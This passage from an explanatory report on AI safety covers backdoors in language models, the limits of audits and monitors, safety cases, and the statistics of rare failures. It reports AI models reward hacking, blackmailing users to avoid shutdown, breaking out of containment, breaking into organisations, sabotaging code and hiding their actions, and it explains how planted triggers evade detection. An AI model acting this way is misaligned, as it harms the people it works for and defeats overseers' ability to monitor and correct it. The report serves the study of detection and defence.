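A stronger theorem covers auditors with full access to the model, but it applies to a much narrower class of networks. Even with all the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training, the auditor can't do meaningfully better than guess whether such a network has a backdoor. Probes, sparse autoencoders and anomaly detectors are all efficient algorithms that work from this information, so for these networks, neither they nor any efficient tool invented later can find the backdoor in advance.

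The networks have one hidden layer. The input weights of its units are random and never change, and training adjusts only the output weights. Goldwasser and colleagues prove the result for two versions:

- For units that compute a cosine, they assume that certain *lattice problems* are hard. These involve finding short vectors in a grid with a great many dimensions, and they also underlie encryption designed to withstand quantum computers.
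- For units that compute $\max(0, z)$, they assume that it is hard to find a *planted clique*, a group of points that are all connected to one another, hidden in a large random network.

A language model has dozens of layers, and training changes all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues present the result as a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive the training that normally follows random initialization. They show, however, that signature backdoors can survive further training.

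The attacker in this theorem needs to tamper only with the random numbers, so a developer could block that route by generating and recording its own random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues also discuss having the outside company prove that it ran the agreed training procedure. This would take considerably more computation than the training itself, and it would not help a client who is paying for training expertise as well as computing power.

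### Noticing a trigger when it arrives

These theorems are about examining a model without a triggering input. A live monitor has an advantage because the trigger must pass through the model to work. With a signature backdoor, only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature, so an auditor without the key cannot trigger the backdoor. But anyone with the matching public key can recognise a valid signature, and the model must do so itself. When a signed input arrives, a monitor attached at the right place could detect the model's signature check succeeding for the first time.

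Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, asked when a defender can notice a trigger in general. Christiano had proposed mechanistic anomaly detection two years earlier, and this work treats a similar problem as a game. An attacker starts with a function $f$ that gives yes-or-no answers. The attacker then receives a randomly drawn trigger $x^*$ and chooses an altered function $f^*$, which must satisfy

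$$P\big(f^*(x) \neq f(x)\big) \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad f^*(x^*) \neq f(x^*)$$

The altered function $f^*$ gives the wrong answer on the trigger but agrees with the original function $f$ on all but a small share $\varepsilon$ of inputs. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives $f$ with an ordinary input or $f^*$ with the trigger. The defender can read the whole function and must say which case it is. A class of functions is *defendable* if a single defender strategy answers correctly with high probability against every attacker.

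The trigger must be random. An attacker who could choose it might start from a function that already contained an oddity and produce the altered version by removing it. The two cases could then look exactly alike, and the defender could not tell which function was normal.

If the defender has unlimited computing power, the outcome depends almost entirely on the *VC dimension* $d$ of the class. This is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains every possible pattern of answers. Straight lines that divide a plane into "yes" and "no" have a VC dimension of 3, because they can separate three suitably placed points in all eight ways but can never do the same for four points in all sixteen. The defender's best chance of winning is

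$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

where $\Theta$ stands for a constant factor. Take a class with a VC dimension of one million. If the altered function differs on one input in a billion, $d\varepsilon$ is 0.001 and the defender nearly always wins. If it differs on one in a hundred thousand, $d\varepsilon$ is 10 and the defender may do no better than guess. Rarity, which makes a trigger so hard to find by testing, makes it easier to notice on arrival, because only a very unusual function in the class can differ from a normal one on so few inputs.

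The defender wins by training substitutes for the suspect function. To train each one, the defender labels random inputs with the suspect function's own answers and fits a new function to them. The defender does this many times and flags the current input if most of the substitutes disagree with the suspect function on it. If each sample contains about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ inputs, the chance that it includes an altered answer is at most one in five, so most of the substitutes are fitted only to the original function's answers. The reference model that Haselhorst and colleagues train is a similar substitute.

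This version of the strategy takes far too long to run, so Christiano and colleagues also studied defenders with limited computing time. A class is *efficiently PAC learnable* ("probably approximately correct") if an efficient algorithm can take random labelled examples of any function in the class and, with high probability, produce a function that makes few errors. Every such class is efficiently defendable against sufficiently rare triggers, because the defender can use that algorithm to train the substitutes. Some classes are efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable.

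The sceptics' view is supported by a result about *polynomial-size circuits*, which cover essentially any computation that a manageable number of logic gates can perform. This class is not efficiently defendable if one-way functions and efficient *indistinguishability obfuscators* exist. An obfuscator rewrites a program so that nobody can feasibly tell which of two equivalent programs it started from. Cryptographers showed in 2021 how to construct one from well-studied assumptions. In the proof, the altered function differs from the original on a single input, so a defender with unlimited time would almost always win, but one with realistic time does barely better than chance, even though it can read every gate and is given the trigger.

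### Monitors that look at the mechanism

Defenders sometimes don't need to use learning. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. To change the answer on very few inputs, an attacker generally has to add many questions that single them out. A defender can therefore flag any input that requires unusually many questions. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, a uniformly random input has less than a one-in-a-million chance of needing 30 questions or more. The check takes no longer than running the tree once.

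Christiano and colleagues call this a *mechanistic* defence because it examines how the function computed its answer. It resembles a monitor that detects when a unit in the toy network fires after 10,000 silent inputs. But they also present an example, found by Thomas Read, that this kind of monitor would miss. Read's logical formula contains a backdoor that acts on exactly one input. On random inputs, every gate receives every possible pattern of signals at least one time in eight, so no single gate is in an unusual state even when the backdoor acts.

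Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes the backdoor. With 40 input bits, the rewritten formula has a part that turns on for only about one in 550 billion random inputs. Whether a monitor finds anything odd can therefore depend on how it describes the computation. This gives some reason to hope that better descriptions of neural networks would help, but nobody has a general method for finding the right one.

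### How far the theorems reach

The results differ in what they ask the detector to do. Of the five below, only one favours the defender.

| Source | Detector's task | Models covered | Assumptions | Efficient detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues | Tell from outputs whether a model has a backdoor | Any classifier | One-way functions | Infeasible |
| Goldwasser and colleagues | Use the weights to find a triggering input | Any classifier with the signature backdoor | One-way functions | Infeasible |
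| Goldwasser and colleagues | Tell from weights and training data whether a model has a backdoor | Two kinds of network with one hidden layer | Hard lattice or planted-clique problems | Infeasible |
| Christiano and colleagues | Notice a random trigger on arrival | Efficiently learnable classes | Sufficiently rare trigger | Possible |
| Christiano and colleagues | Notice a random trigger on arrival | Polynomial-size circuits | One-way functions and obfuscation | Infeasible for some circuits |

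Only the circuit theorem supports the claim that a live monitor can fail while the structure is acting. It shows that no efficient method works for every circuit, but a method could still work for most of the models that developers train. It also gives the defender less information than a real monitor often has. In the game, the wrong answer is a plain yes or no that looks as harmless as the right one. If an agent starts deleting a hospital's backups, a monitor can recognise the harm without working out whether the prompt contained a trigger.

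Defenders may also be able to neutralise a backdoor they cannot detect. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a method that adds random noise to several copies of each input and averages the model's answers. If the trigger is a change much smaller than the noise, the average hardly depends on it. The method needs a bound on the size of the change, and more noise makes the model less accurate. It is better suited to a loan model triggered by a few altered digits in an application than to a sleeper agent triggered by a year stated openly in the prompt.

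The theorems are also about adversaries who build a structure to escape detection, so they apply most directly to a client who buys a model from a supplier it does not trust. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the obfuscated circuits in their proof, but they find it much more plausible that a trained model could be obfuscated in the informal sense of being very hard to understand. The proofs do not settle whether training produces narrow hidden dangers, which is an empirical question.

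Developers also know more about their models than the defender in the game does, because they have the training data and can record the whole training process. In the circuit proof, knowing one secret value from the construction would make the trigger easy to recognise. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to see versions of the game in which the defender learns how the function came about.

However, their positive results may not carry over to a model that learns to behave well only during training. The substitutes work because the trigger is random, so a fresh round of learning is unlikely to reproduce the altered answer. A naturally deceptive model's behaviour would come from its architecture and training data, and similar training could give the substitutes the same flaw. If they all agreed with the suspect model, the defender would see nothing wrong.

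### Limited evidence and restricted access

Sceptics do not conclude that internal checks are useless. They recommend treating a clean result as evidence that lowers the odds of a hidden structure by a limited amount. Let $p$ be a small prior chance that a model contains a dangerous structure, $u$ the share of such structures that no check could find, and $r$ the chance that an audit finds one of the others. After a clean audit, the remaining chance is roughly

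$$p\,\big[u + (1-u)(1-r)\big]$$

Suppose $p$ is 1%, $u$ is 20%, and $r$ is 58%, the success rate of the best tool in AuditBench. A clean audit then lowers the chance from 1% to about 0.54%. A perfect audit of everything findable would lower it to 0.2%, and further auditing could not reduce it any more. The theorems imply that $u$ need not be zero but don't give its value, so developers have to estimate it by judgement.

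Because some doubt remains, sceptics also want to restrict what a model can do. Restrictions don't depend on recognising the danger. If an office agent would copy confidential files once it had administrator rights, withholding those rights prevents the harm even if nobody learns about the flaw. OpenAI reasons similarly about its own research environments. It writes that because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, it trains frontier models without live internet access, inside layers of isolation that its strongest models regularly try to break.

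Restrictions can fail too. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. Sceptics therefore want developers to argue for safety on several grounds, so that the argument still holds if one of them turns out to be wrong.

### Safety cases

Such an argument is called a *safety case*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to industries where failures can kill people, and describes a safety case as an organised argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes them as one way for AI developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. The developer has to argue that the system is safe, and the absence of alarms is only one part of that argument.

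OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unplanned complexity.

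The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three technical safeguards: training that avoids rewarding bad behaviour, containment, and live monitoring. OpenAI's guidelines also call for records of agents' activity that nobody can alter. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, a colleague must write a dissent that looks for flaws in each safety case, and the training team must answer it. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can each veto a training run. The run stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alarm in time.

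The monitoring requirement is high recall on *known* types of misalignment, so against a structure nobody has imagined, the safety case has to rely more on containment. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, worries that the guidelines list risks one by one. He thinks they would be a large improvement if OpenAI carried them out in full, but would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wants an attempt at misbehaviour to count as an incident even when a safeguard blocks it. This matters for rare structures because a blocked attempt may be the only warning developers get.

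Several safeguards are much stronger than one only if they fail independently. Suppose that training, containment and monitoring each fail to stop one danger in ten. If the failures are independent, one danger in a thousand gets past all three. But if 2% of dangers defeat all three for a common reason, at least twenty times as many get through. A model that recognises tests could make all three fail together by behaving well in alignment evaluations, in attempts to break the containment, and in the exercises that developers use to check their monitors. The Indian Express reports that the guidelines ask developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set levels at which they must block a run.

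### What restrictions cost

The usual reply is that a model becomes less useful when it can do less. An agent with no internet access can't book travel or install current software, and one without administrator rights can't repair a server. Precautions also place a considerable burden on developers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on models meant for release for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Tighter security caused significant costs and delays to research, and the wider monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

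OpenAI accepts that its requirements slow releases. According to the Greek outlet InfoCom, the company also says its later pause hurt it competitively, and it argues for common standards so that more cautious developers are not at a disadvantage. Without such standards, a cautious developer may lose customers to one whose models have the same undetected flaws and fewer restrictions.

Sceptics can answer that developers need not restrict everything equally. Requiring a person to approve the deletion of backups takes a few minutes on rare occasions, while cutting an agent off from the internet hampers it on nearly every task. But the theorems do not help developers decide how much to restrict a model, because the possibility of an undetectable structure remains for harmless and dangerous models alike, however well they behave. To justify a burdensome restriction, sceptics need some estimate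 of how likely such a structure is and how much harm it could do.

OpenAI's restrictions are tightest during research. The company says that alignment and system-level controls matter more as models gain wider access in deployment, and the September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they do not apply once a model is in use. Customers want agents to have the access that makes them useful, but granting it means relying more on evidence that the model is aligned, which is the evidence sceptics trust least.

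## Whether ordinary training produces narrow dangers, and how harmful they could be

An attacker has to plant the backdoors in the cryptographic proofs, but a developer that trains its own models also has to consider what flaws training could introduce by accident. Fixed tests and live probes may be enough if these flaws are rarely narrow enough to escape a test suite, or can do little damage when they are. If narrow flaws are common and potentially catastrophic, the case for audits before release and for restricting what models can do is much stronger.

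### Harmful behaviour from harmless examples

An *inductive backdoor* is a trigger-dependent behaviour that a model infers from a pattern in its training data, even though the data never showed that behaviour. Suppose a sales assistant learns from examples to offer a 5% discount in spring, 10% in summer and 15% in autumn. It might then offer 20% in winter. No example was dated in winter, so a developer who read them all would find nothing wrong.

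Betley and colleagues described inductive backdoors in December 2025. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses the company's model Claude Mythos Preview, classes them as "proxy misalignment", a flaw caused by biased or unbalanced data in which each example may look harmless by itself.

A simpler experiment from the same work had the trigger in the training data but not the harmful behaviour. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the training set, which contained 90 questions with answers that fitted Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for favourite composer. All 90 asked for the answer between the same two markers. Another 3,000 examples were ordinary, so the Hitler questions made up about 3% of the data. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, trained on this set, normally called itself ChatGPT and behaved well. When a prompt asked for the markers, it took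 on Hitler's character and became misaligned more broadly. In Dubiński and colleagues' own tests with the markers, such models said they were Hitler in 31% of responses and gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions in 11%.

Researchers chose those 90 questions, so the experiment shows that harmless-looking data can create a backdoor, but not how often real data does. Mahmoud and colleagues produced a bias towards Israel in a similar way, from a list of dishes.

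### Bad examples among good ones

Real training data may also include some plainly bad examples. Earlier work found that a model finetuned on insecure code starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect known as *emergent misalignment*. Mixing in good examples seemed to remove the effect, but Dubiński and colleagues found that the model can still behave badly when a cue is present.

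Researchers finetuned GPT-4o on recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was normal. When fish dishes made up 20% of the recipes, the model gave no misaligned answers to general questions. Its answers were also fine when a user complained of being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. When asked how to make quick money "in the maritime industry", it gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time. The model did as well on a standard test of truthfulness as it had before the training.

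In another experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on a mix of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat. The model gave misaligned answers to the usual questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the time when the system prompt told it to format its answer as a Python string. The researchers also trained a model on insecure code alone, then on 10,000 good conversations. That lowered the rate with the Python format to 0.41%, still above the near-zero rate without it.

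Another remedy, *inoculation prompting*, adds an instruction to the training examples that makes the bad behaviour seem expected, so the model has less reason to infer that it has a bad character. Anthropic uses it as a backup when training its models. Dubiński and colleagues tried it on the Hitler data with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The character nearly disappeared in nine of ten models when the instruction was absent. When they put the instruction back, the models identified themselves as Hitler almost every time. Even the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, brought the character back at substantial rates.

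The effect may be weaker in real reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own responses. On a different dataset, of deliberately false trivia answers, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under the exact training instruction 11.6% of the time when trained on its own responses and 21.6% when trained on another model's.

These experiments were small and used deliberately bad data. The triggers were fairly broad, since any mention of the sea could work, and they resembled the bad examples. A developer who knew those examples could write similar test prompts. This method would not help with an inductive backdoor, because there are no bad examples to copy.

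Released models have cue-dependent flaws too. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, found them in Claude 4.5, GPT-5.1, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3. Developers assemble training data from many separate datasets, each aimed at one behaviour, and a model can learn accidental links, such as between the format of a question and the expected response. For example, models rejected true facts when a question took a particular form. This is the most direct evidence that ordinary training produces such behaviours without an attacker, though rejecting a true fact is far less harmful than deleting a hospital's records.

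### A model trained on faulty tasks

More worryingly, reinforcement learning may reward a model for cheating if its automatically scored tasks are badly designed. Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic tested how many such tasks together affect a model, in an experiment published in August 2026. According to *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), they trained the model on 80 environments that they had identified as vulnerable to reward hacking, and it went on to misbehave far outside those environments. They also looked for reasoning about how the model was being graded and flagged one such pattern, "grader sycophancy", in 27% of episodes.

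The blog Astral Codex Ten reports that the trained model, a version of Claude Opus, was no worse than the regular one on alignment tests unrelated to hacking, benchmarks or grading. It refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape to the open internet when someone urged it to. Anthropic could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making a grader clearly visible. The misbehaviour had therefore spread to new kinds of task, but it still depended on a cue.

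That cue is unusual because it is more likely to appear in a test than in ordinary use. A fixed probe suite full of scored tasks might well include it, but one made to look like everyday conversation might not. The cue also occurs in deployment, as when a coding agent has to pass automatic checks before anyone accepts its work. The blogger nostalgebraist, whose argument Astral Codex Ten summarises, suspects that planned misbehaviour stays within graded tasks while habits such as overconfidence spread everywhere. His evidence comes mostly from his own daily use of two models, so it is weak evidence about rare events.

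Qi and colleagues deliberately used faulty environments, but Anthropic's regular models have also done serious damage under unusual conditions. Some broke into real organisations during cybersecurity tests that gave them internet access by mistake. In his review *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi counts 141,006 occasions of unintended access and three break-ins, or about one per 47,000. Anthropic found the break-ins only in a large review of past tests, and it acknowledges that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added a test in which a model is told to break into a practice system but cannot do so within the rules.

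These break-ins were rare, but they may not have come from a separate hidden structure. The Mythos Preview update describes a more general tendency to ignore instructions and common sense when something blocks a task. Anthropic's monitors also found dishonesty about such actions, or steps that made them harder to notice, in fewer than 0.0002% of completions (one in 500,000). If these rare cases use the same computation as the milder ones, developers already have examples to train a probe on.

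### Coherent and context-dependent misalignment

Anthropic's update also gives the main argument that narrow flaws are less dangerous than broad ones. It contrasts context-dependent misalignment with *coherent misalignment*, in which the model acts as a single, broadly consistent agent with bad aims. Misaligned computation influences most of what such a model does, even when its actions look innocent. A model with context-dependent misalignment is more like a set of characters, at least one of them bad, and may behave perfectly well until something brings that character out. Anthropic treats the two as ends of a scale and suggests roughly measuring where a model falls on it by the share of possible inputs that would trigger misaligned computation.

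A coherently misaligned model is more likely than one with a narrow trigger to be misaligned when a good opportunity for harm arises. Much of the danger in sabotaging important research, for instance, may lie in a few decisive moments, and the narrow trigger would have to appear at one of them. A coherently misaligned model can also take a small step in one session to prepare for a larger one in another, which a narrowly triggered model could do only if its trigger kept recurring or if the triggered bad character gained control over later inputs.

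Broad misalignment usually shows up during training, where developers penalise it, so a model that is still broadly misaligned afterwards is more likely to have learned to hide it. Narrow misalignment may never have been penalised, so a model with it could misbehave openly, which would make the behaviour easier for a live monitor to catch. If a model rarely misbehaves, developers can also use copies of it to supervise one another, provided the copies don't all fail together.

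The same breadth makes coherent misalignment easier to find before release, because more of an auditor's tests will trigger it. A narrowly misaligned model can pass even hostile, high-stakes tests because it is aligned on those inputs. Anthropic therefore gives its audits less weight for narrow flaws and relies more on monitoring the model's use inside the company. It expects context-dependent flaws not to pose a risk of significant harm, "at least at current capability levels".

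If the argument is right, a fixed probe suite is best suited to detecting the more dangerous kind of misalignment. A coherent aim would influence computation on most test inputs, so developers could easily find inputs that activate it and concentrate on building probes that recognise it. Dangers the suite never triggered would tend to be less harmful.

Anthropic used the distinction before April and has kept it since. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from February already had a heading that claimed "limited context-dependent misalignment". The August report, as thezvi quotes it, calls misalignment over a broad range of inputs "pervasive" and treats coherence as a separate property. It breaks down each kind of risk as

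$$\text{risk} = P(\text{misalignment occurs}) \times \text{harm if it occurs} \times \text{share of harm not prevented}$$

Anthropic considers unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment very unlikely, but is only somewhat confident that it could prevent the resulting catastrophe. It rates the expected harm from unknown context-dependent misalignment as low, though less confidently, and thinks it would probably prevent a catastrophe from it. The argument therefore still holds, but Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its overall estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the cybersecurity incidents.

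### When a narrow trigger could do great harm

The argument is weakest where the trigger and the opportunity occur together. Suppose a trigger appears in one task in a million, and one task in a thousand gives an agent enough access to do serious damage. The two coincide once in a billion tasks if they are unrelated, but once in a million if the trigger appears only when the agent has that access. thezvi raises the same problem, pointing out that the context could simply be that the model has a lot to gain, or is confident that nobody is testing it.

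Anthropic concedes that there may be some reason to expect such a link, and that good opportunities might reliably bring out rare misaligned actions. It expects this to be "rare, but possible". Research on AI agents provides some evidence of a link. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud in simulated high-stakes work. A year earlier, the same researchers had reported models that blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. Anthropic believes that Claude models learned the blackmail in pretraining and that later training did not suppress it enough. The researchers built these situations to be high-stakes, so the results don't show how often real work would produce the same behaviour.

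Anthropic also argues that a model which attacks at all will probably attack more than once, giving monitors several chances to notice. If a model has $n$ good opportunities and attacks independently on each with probability $p$, the chance of exactly one attack is

$$P(Y=1) = n\,p\,(1-p)^{n-1}$$

The probability of exactly one attack is highest when $p = 1/n$, where it is about 37% for large $n$. The model is therefore more likely than not to attack either never or at least twice. But if it never attacks, there is nothing to catch. Among the cases with at least one attack, 58% have exactly one at the same $p$, and 95% do if the trigger is so rare that the expected number of attacks is 0.1. Repeated chances to catch the model therefore help least when the danger is narrow.

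A single attack may also be enough to cause serious harm. Anthropic excludes attacks that change the model's weights or prompts to discourage later ones, and it accepts that monitors which review actions afterwards are unsuitable when the damage is permanent. Its other safeguards, which try to block actions before they happen, vary in effectiveness by type of attack.

Many copies of a model may meet the same trigger at once. Anthropic's answer mainly concerns triggers that spread from one copy to another. It expects that a person or a monitor would probably notice if a large piece of triggering text reached hundreds of copies over a few days, and says this limits the risk where an attack takes days or the damage is recoverable. But copies can meet the same trigger without it spreading between them. If 10,000 copies of a maintenance agent install the same software update overnight, and the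 update's version number is the trigger, the developer has no chance to learn from one incident before the rest occur.

Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that the risk of such spread will grow as agents get better at bypassing security measures and companies let them keep more information between sessions. It notes that the Mythos update is the only company risk report to discuss this spread explicitly.

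A change in use can also make a rare condition common. If the GPT-4o model trained partly on insecure code were used in a product that requires every answer to be a Python string, it would misbehave far more often, with no change in its weights. Anthropic relies on its own employees' use of a model to reveal such behaviour, because that use probably includes most of the opportunities for misbehaviour that it worries about. But it concedes that this use may be less varied than its tests, and that a new internal tool could trigger behaviour nobody has seen. Its audit missed a model organism that misbehaved only after several sessions with a shared memory file, which its employees' current use does not involve.

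### A worked comparison

An illustrative calculation shows how much depends on whether the trigger coincides with the opportunity for harm. Suppose an agent carries out $N$ = 100 million tasks a year. Let $\pi$ be the share of tasks that trigger a failure, $c$ the share of those in which the agent has enough access to do the harm, $H$ the cost of each harmful event, and $m$ the share of harm that safeguards prevent. The expected yearly harm is

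$$E = N\,\pi\,c\,H\,(1-m)$$

All the values below are invented. The higher $m$ for the minor failure assumes that users soon notice and report it.

| Failure | $\pi$ | $c$ | $H$ | $m$ | Expected yearly harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong date in a document | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | $20 | 90% | $200,000 |
| Records deleted, trigger unrelated to access | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1,000 | $50 million | 50% | $250,000 |
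| Records deleted, trigger is the access itself | 1 in 10 million | 1 | $50 million | 50% | $250 million |

The first two failures have about the same expected harm, although the wrong date occurs 100,000 times a year and the unrelated trigger creates a chance to delete records only about once a century. The trigger in the last row is no more common, but its expected harm is a thousand times greater.

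The value of a better monitor changes just as much. Raising $m$ from 50% to 90% for the deletions would save $200,000 a year if the trigger is unrelated to access, and $200 million if the trigger is the access itself. A developer who has not found the trigger cannot tell which applies. Withholding the power to delete records sets $c$ to zero in both cases.

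## What a finite sample can say about rare behaviour

That comparison treated $\pi$, the share of tasks that trigger a failure, as known. Developers usually have to estimate it from tests in which the failure never happened. Such tests put an upper limit on how common the failure can be, but that limit is far too high to rule out a failure as rare as the deleted records.

### The rule of three

Suppose a failure occurs with probability $p$ on each run, independently of the other runs. The chance of $n$ runs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. By the usual 95% standard, the largest $p$ still compatible with a clean sample is the one that would produce such a sample 5% of the time:

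$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the statistical *rule of three*, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000 after 100,000 clean runs. At 10 million runs a day, that would mean up to 300 failures a day. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take 30 million clean runs, which is three days of use.

The bound covers only failures that the testers would have noticed. If the only evidence is that a probe with 43% recall raised no alarm, the sample bounds the rate of flagged failures, $0.43\,p$, so the bound on $p$ rises to about $7/n$, or 700 failures a day. If the probe doesn't respond to the structure at all, the absence of alarms puts no bound on $p$.

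The calculation also assumes that deployment resembles the sample, and this assumption is often false for a dormant structure. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 test runs gave an agent administrator rights. For a failure that needs those rights, $n$ is 1,000 and the bound is 3 in 1,000. If a fifth of the 10 million daily runs have such rights, there could be 6,000 failures a day. If no test run had them, $n$ is zero and there is no bound.

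Test runs are also not always independent. Testers may write a few hundred tasks and have a language model reword them. If the 100,000 runs are 500 tasks in 200 wordings each, and the trigger depends only on the task, the sample counts as only 500 independent trials. The bound is then 0.6%, or up to 60,000 failures a day. Failures may also cluster in deployment. An average of 300 a day could mean none for 99 days and 30,000 on the hundredth, for example because every copy of an agent receives the same software update that day.

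### The limits of testing in safety-critical software

Engineers of safety-critical software faced this problem decades ago. In *“Validation of ultra-high dependability…” – 20 years on* (2011), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini recall that some systems were required to have a failure probability below one in a billion per hour. By the rule of three, showing this by testing would take three billion hours without a failure, which is about 342,000 years, or 342 years with a thousand copies running in parallel.

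In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli concluded that statistical methods cannot establish reliability at the levels such software needs. They also found that models that predict how reliability improves as engineers fix faults do not remove the need for excessive testing. In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini observed in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that developers of the most critical software usually did not rigorously demonstrate that it met its targets. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding class of system, but recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

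Combining safeguards does not avoid the problem, because the gain depends on the safeguards failing independently. Butler and Finelli considered systems that run several separately written versions of a program, and found that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at very high reliability. Similarly, a developer would need to test two monitors on millions of dangerous events to confirm that together they miss only one in a million.

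Testing is still very effective against moderately rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 independent runs will almost certainly appear in a sample of 10,000. Problems arise when the sample is much smaller than the number of runs in deployment.

### Patterns that have not appeared yet

The rule of three bounds the rate of one kind of failure. *Good–Turing estimation*, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, estimates how much of future activity will be of kinds that nobody has seen. If $N_1$ is the number of patterns that appeared exactly once in $n$ readings, then

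$$P(\text{next reading shows a new pattern}) \approx \frac{N_1}{n}$$

Suppose a developer sorts 10,000 readings of a model's activations by which features are most active, and 40 of them show a pattern that no other reading shows. About 0.4% of new readings should then show a pattern that was not in the sample. If the developer removed one reading at random, the chance that its pattern was missing from the other 9,999 would be 40 in 10,000. The chance is nearly the same for a new reading compared with all 10,000.

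At 10 million readings a day, 0.4% is 40,000 readings. The estimate is useful for planning anomaly detection because it predicts how many alarms a monitor will raise if it flags every new pattern. It does not measure how many of those patterns are dangerous. The estimate also depends on how finely the developer divides the readings. If every small difference in the activations counts as a new pattern, all 10,000 readings in the sample are unique and the estimate is 100%.

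A single rare structure has almost no influence on the estimate. If its pattern appears once in ten million readings, it adds an average of 0.001 to $N_1$ in a sample of 10,000. A developer could find no patterns that appeared only once, estimate that the chance of seeing a new one is negligible, and still have a model with a dangerous trigger.

### Extrapolating from the largest risks

Counting failures discards some useful information, because two requests may both be refused even though one came much closer to getting a harmful answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to predict failures that have not yet happened. It measures each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a sampled answer shows the behaviour. A model that refuses a request hundreds of times might still comply once in 10,000 tries.

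Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. Jones and colleagues take the ten highest values in a test set and fit the curve

$$-\log Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}$$

where $C$ and $k$ are constants. The form comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Suppose that $Q$ is $10^{-10}$ for one query in 100 and $10^{-9}$ for one in 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a tenth while $n$ grew tenfold. If this continues, the exponent will be 8.1 at 10,000 queries and about 5.9 at ten million. The riskiest of ten million queries would then have roughly one chance in 800,000 of producing the behaviour.

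To test the method, the researchers had a language model generate 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous substances. They then used 100 to 1,000 of these requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted all the scores instead of only the highest, was too low 72% of the time.

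The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average.

Jones and colleagues also gave a model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, under thousands of system prompts. The cases that matter most are those where no test prompt had made the model more likely to choose the bad action than the good one. In those cases, the forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.18 for the simpler method.

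All the forecasts assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same source. They also extend at most three orders of magnitude beyond the sample, but going from 1,000 test queries to 10 million in deployment would take four. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test set may not reach far enough into the tail for the curve to hold. They suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability during deployment to measure how close a model is to the behaviour. Developers could also track their highest probe scores, but the experiments do not show that probe scores follow such a curve.

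### Making rare events common

Another approach is to sample from a distribution in which the failure is more common, then correct for the change. This is *importance sampling*. If ordinary inputs follow a distribution $p$ and the tester draws from $q$, then

$$P(\text{failure}) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[x \text{ causes failure}]\right]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. Suppose that one ordinary input in a million causes a failure, and that the tester makes these inputs 10,000 times as common. About ten of 1,000 draws will then fail. Each counts as only 1/10,000 of a failure, which gives an estimate of $10 \times 0.0001 / 1000$, or one in a million.

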